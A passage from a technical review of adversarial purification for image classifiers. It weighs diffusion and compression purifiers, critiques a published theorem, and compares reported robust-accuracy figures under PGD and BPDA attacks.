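Now suppose the classifier's boundary is badly placed, so it labels only values above 0.9 as $+1$. A change of 0.1 is enough to fool the classifier on its own, but with the denoiser the input has to fall below 0.37, a change of 0.63. The denoiser has in effect moved the boundary away from the clean image and towards the midpoint between the classes.

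This fits the earlier finding that purifiers help ordinary classifiers but not adversarially trained ones, whose boundaries training has already moved.

The example also shows that extrapolating from the slope at the clean image can be wrong. The slope at $+1$ is 0.005, which would suggest that the attacker needs a change of about 18, when the actual figure is 0.63. Liu and Wei checked for this problem on CIFAR-10 and found a nearly constant compression rate, from 0.230 for random noise of 2/255 to 0.239 for 16/255. But they checked only random directions, and the slope may change much faster along the path to the nearest wrong label. Measuring the rate along successful attacks would be more informative.

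### Does an attack take control of the purifier?

Another explanation is that a diffusion model projects every input onto the set of natural images, where the classifier works well. The basis for it is a result from Xiao and colleagues, who showed that an exact diffusion model draws its output from the posterior described earlier. The output should therefore be a natural image near the input. (For DiffPure, the input here means the noised image, rescaled to its original contrast.)

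Kassis and colleagues reject this explanation. They state in Theorem 3.1 that an attack using accurate gradients optimises the whole denoising process and adversarially changes the score network's parameters.

1. The score network is a learned model, so it can make errors on unusual inputs. This is true, and the result from Xiao and colleagues doesn't cover such errors.
2. The network receives an image that depends on the attacker's input $x$, so the proof writes its parameters as $\theta_x$. This is only notation. The network has the same weights $\theta$ for every input.
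3. The attacker maximises the expected probability of a wrong label. If $\pi$ is the sequence of images during denoising and $\hat x_0$ is the last of them, this is $Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \hat x_0)\, p_{\theta_x}(\pi \mid x)\, d\pi$.
4. For a given $\hat x_0$, the classifier's verdict doesn't depend on $x$. When one differentiates $Q$, the derivative therefore falls only on the purifier's distribution $p_{\theta_x}(\pi\mid x)$. Given enough smoothness, this is correct.
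5. One can also write the same gradient as an average over the purifier's noise, $-\mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x M_y(f_r(x))]$, where $M_y$ is the classifier's probability for the true class. Backpropagation through many purifications estimates this average, and its random error shrinks as the number of purifications grows. This is correct too.
6. The attack therefore changes the parameters $\theta_x$ and turns the purifier into a generator of adversarial images. This doesn't follow.

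Replacing $\theta_x$ with a constant $\theta$ changes none of the calculations, so the proof does not involve changing parameters. When the attacker changes the input, a fixed function gives a different distribution of outputs.

Step 4 also doesn't show that the attack targets the purifier instead of the classifier. In step 5, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of both, and which one seems to matter depends on how one writes the integral. For a defence that only adds Gaussian noise to the image, the same derivation puts the whole derivative on the noise distribution, but that doesn't mean the attacker has corrupted the noise.

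The theorem also does not establish whether purified images are natural. An attack could succeed because errors in the score network produce unnatural images, because a natural image of the wrong class lies near the input, or because the classifier mislabels a natural image of the right class. Asking people to label the purified images that fool the classifier would help to distinguish these cases.

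### Do better generative models purify better?

Nie and colleagues compared several kinds of generative model as purifiers on CelebA-HQ portraits, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and a classifier that detects glasses. Robust accuracy was 0% with a variational autoencoder (VAE), 11% to 75% with GANs and about 90% with their diffusion model. The ranking suggests that better generators make better purifiers, but they compared the models under only one attack, BPDA with EOT.

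The VAE really does fail, because its score is low even under a weak attack. Diffusion's high score is inconclusive, since BPDA greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10 and is probably even less accurate at the high noise levels that Nie and colleagues used here. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of diffusion's lead is real.

Comparisons between diffusion models are more convincing. DiffPure's usual network and the smaller DDPM use essentially the same noise schedule. With the same classifier and 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, Liu and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 48.9% for the larger network and 41.0% for the smaller one. Du and colleagues also found the larger network more robust, with 45.7% compared with 40.2%. The larger network also had higher clean accuracy in both studies, which may account for part of the gain.

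A newer diffusion model, EDM, scored still higher in Liu and colleagues' tests, at 62.5% under their shorter attack, compared with 56.0% for DiffPure. However, they ran EDM at a noise level of 0.5, while DiffPure's corresponds to 0.34 on the same scale, so the higher score could reflect more noise as well as a better model.

Generating better images is neither sufficient nor necessary for higher robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues' adversarial retraining raised the small DDPM's robust accuracy by about four points while making its generated images somewhat worse.

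*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied the question using image compression. A compression model discards detail to save space and then reconstructs the picture. Some models minimise only the difference from the original, which often leaves blur. Others are also trained to make their reconstructions look like natural images, filling in plausible texture where the original detail is gone. Two of the models, CRDR and MRIC, allow this realism to be adjusted within a single network.

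These purifiers are deterministic, which removes the complications of secret noise. On ImageNet at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, with a ResNet-50, the results for CRDR under PGD with exact gradients were:

| Realism | Clean accuracy | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46.1% | 16.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| High | 62.0% | 36.1% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

MRIC showed the same pattern under ten steps, with 26.7% at low realism and 39.0% at high realism.

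Räber and colleagues checked for gradient masking. One older model, Hyperprior, seemed almost immune to exact-gradient PGD, with 78.8% accuracy. Replacing its gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result, so its gradients were useless to the attacker. Attacking with gradients from a substitute network trained to imitate Hyperprior cut accuracy to 1.0%. For CRDR at 4/255, exact gradients worked better than the substitute, and the loss surface was no rougher at high realism than at low realism.

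Realism is still not clearly the cause. The low-realism version was already 16 points worse on clean images, probably because its artefacts confuse the classifier, and this accounts for part of the robustness gap. With CRDR, 31% of the images classified correctly when clean were still classified correctly after 400 steps at high realism, compared with 17% at low realism. This comparison is still biased towards the realistic version, because a classifier that is more accurate on the reconstructions probably also has larger safety margins on them. Fine-tuning the classifier on each version's outputs would be a fairer test.

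The study also describes CRDR's robustness, at 35.9%, as comparable to published results of 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for the eight-round schedule. But the CRDR figure comes from an attack with only ten steps, and increasing the attack to 400 steps nearly halved it. CRDR's advantage in speed is more certain, as it purified 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while the eight-round schedule took over an hour.

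Placing CRDR in front of each of the 11 leading adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench lowered its accuracy. This agrees with the results for diffusion purifiers and with the two-image example.

The purifier's training data also matter. Du and colleagues report that a diffusion model trained on one dataset can help to defend images from another, but that its performance is limited by how similar the two datasets are. Blurring alone wouldn't depend on training data, so this supports the view that what the purifier learned about natural images contributes to the defence. It doesn't show that this learning removes perturbations, because a purifier trained on different images may also perform worse by damaging content that the classifier needs.
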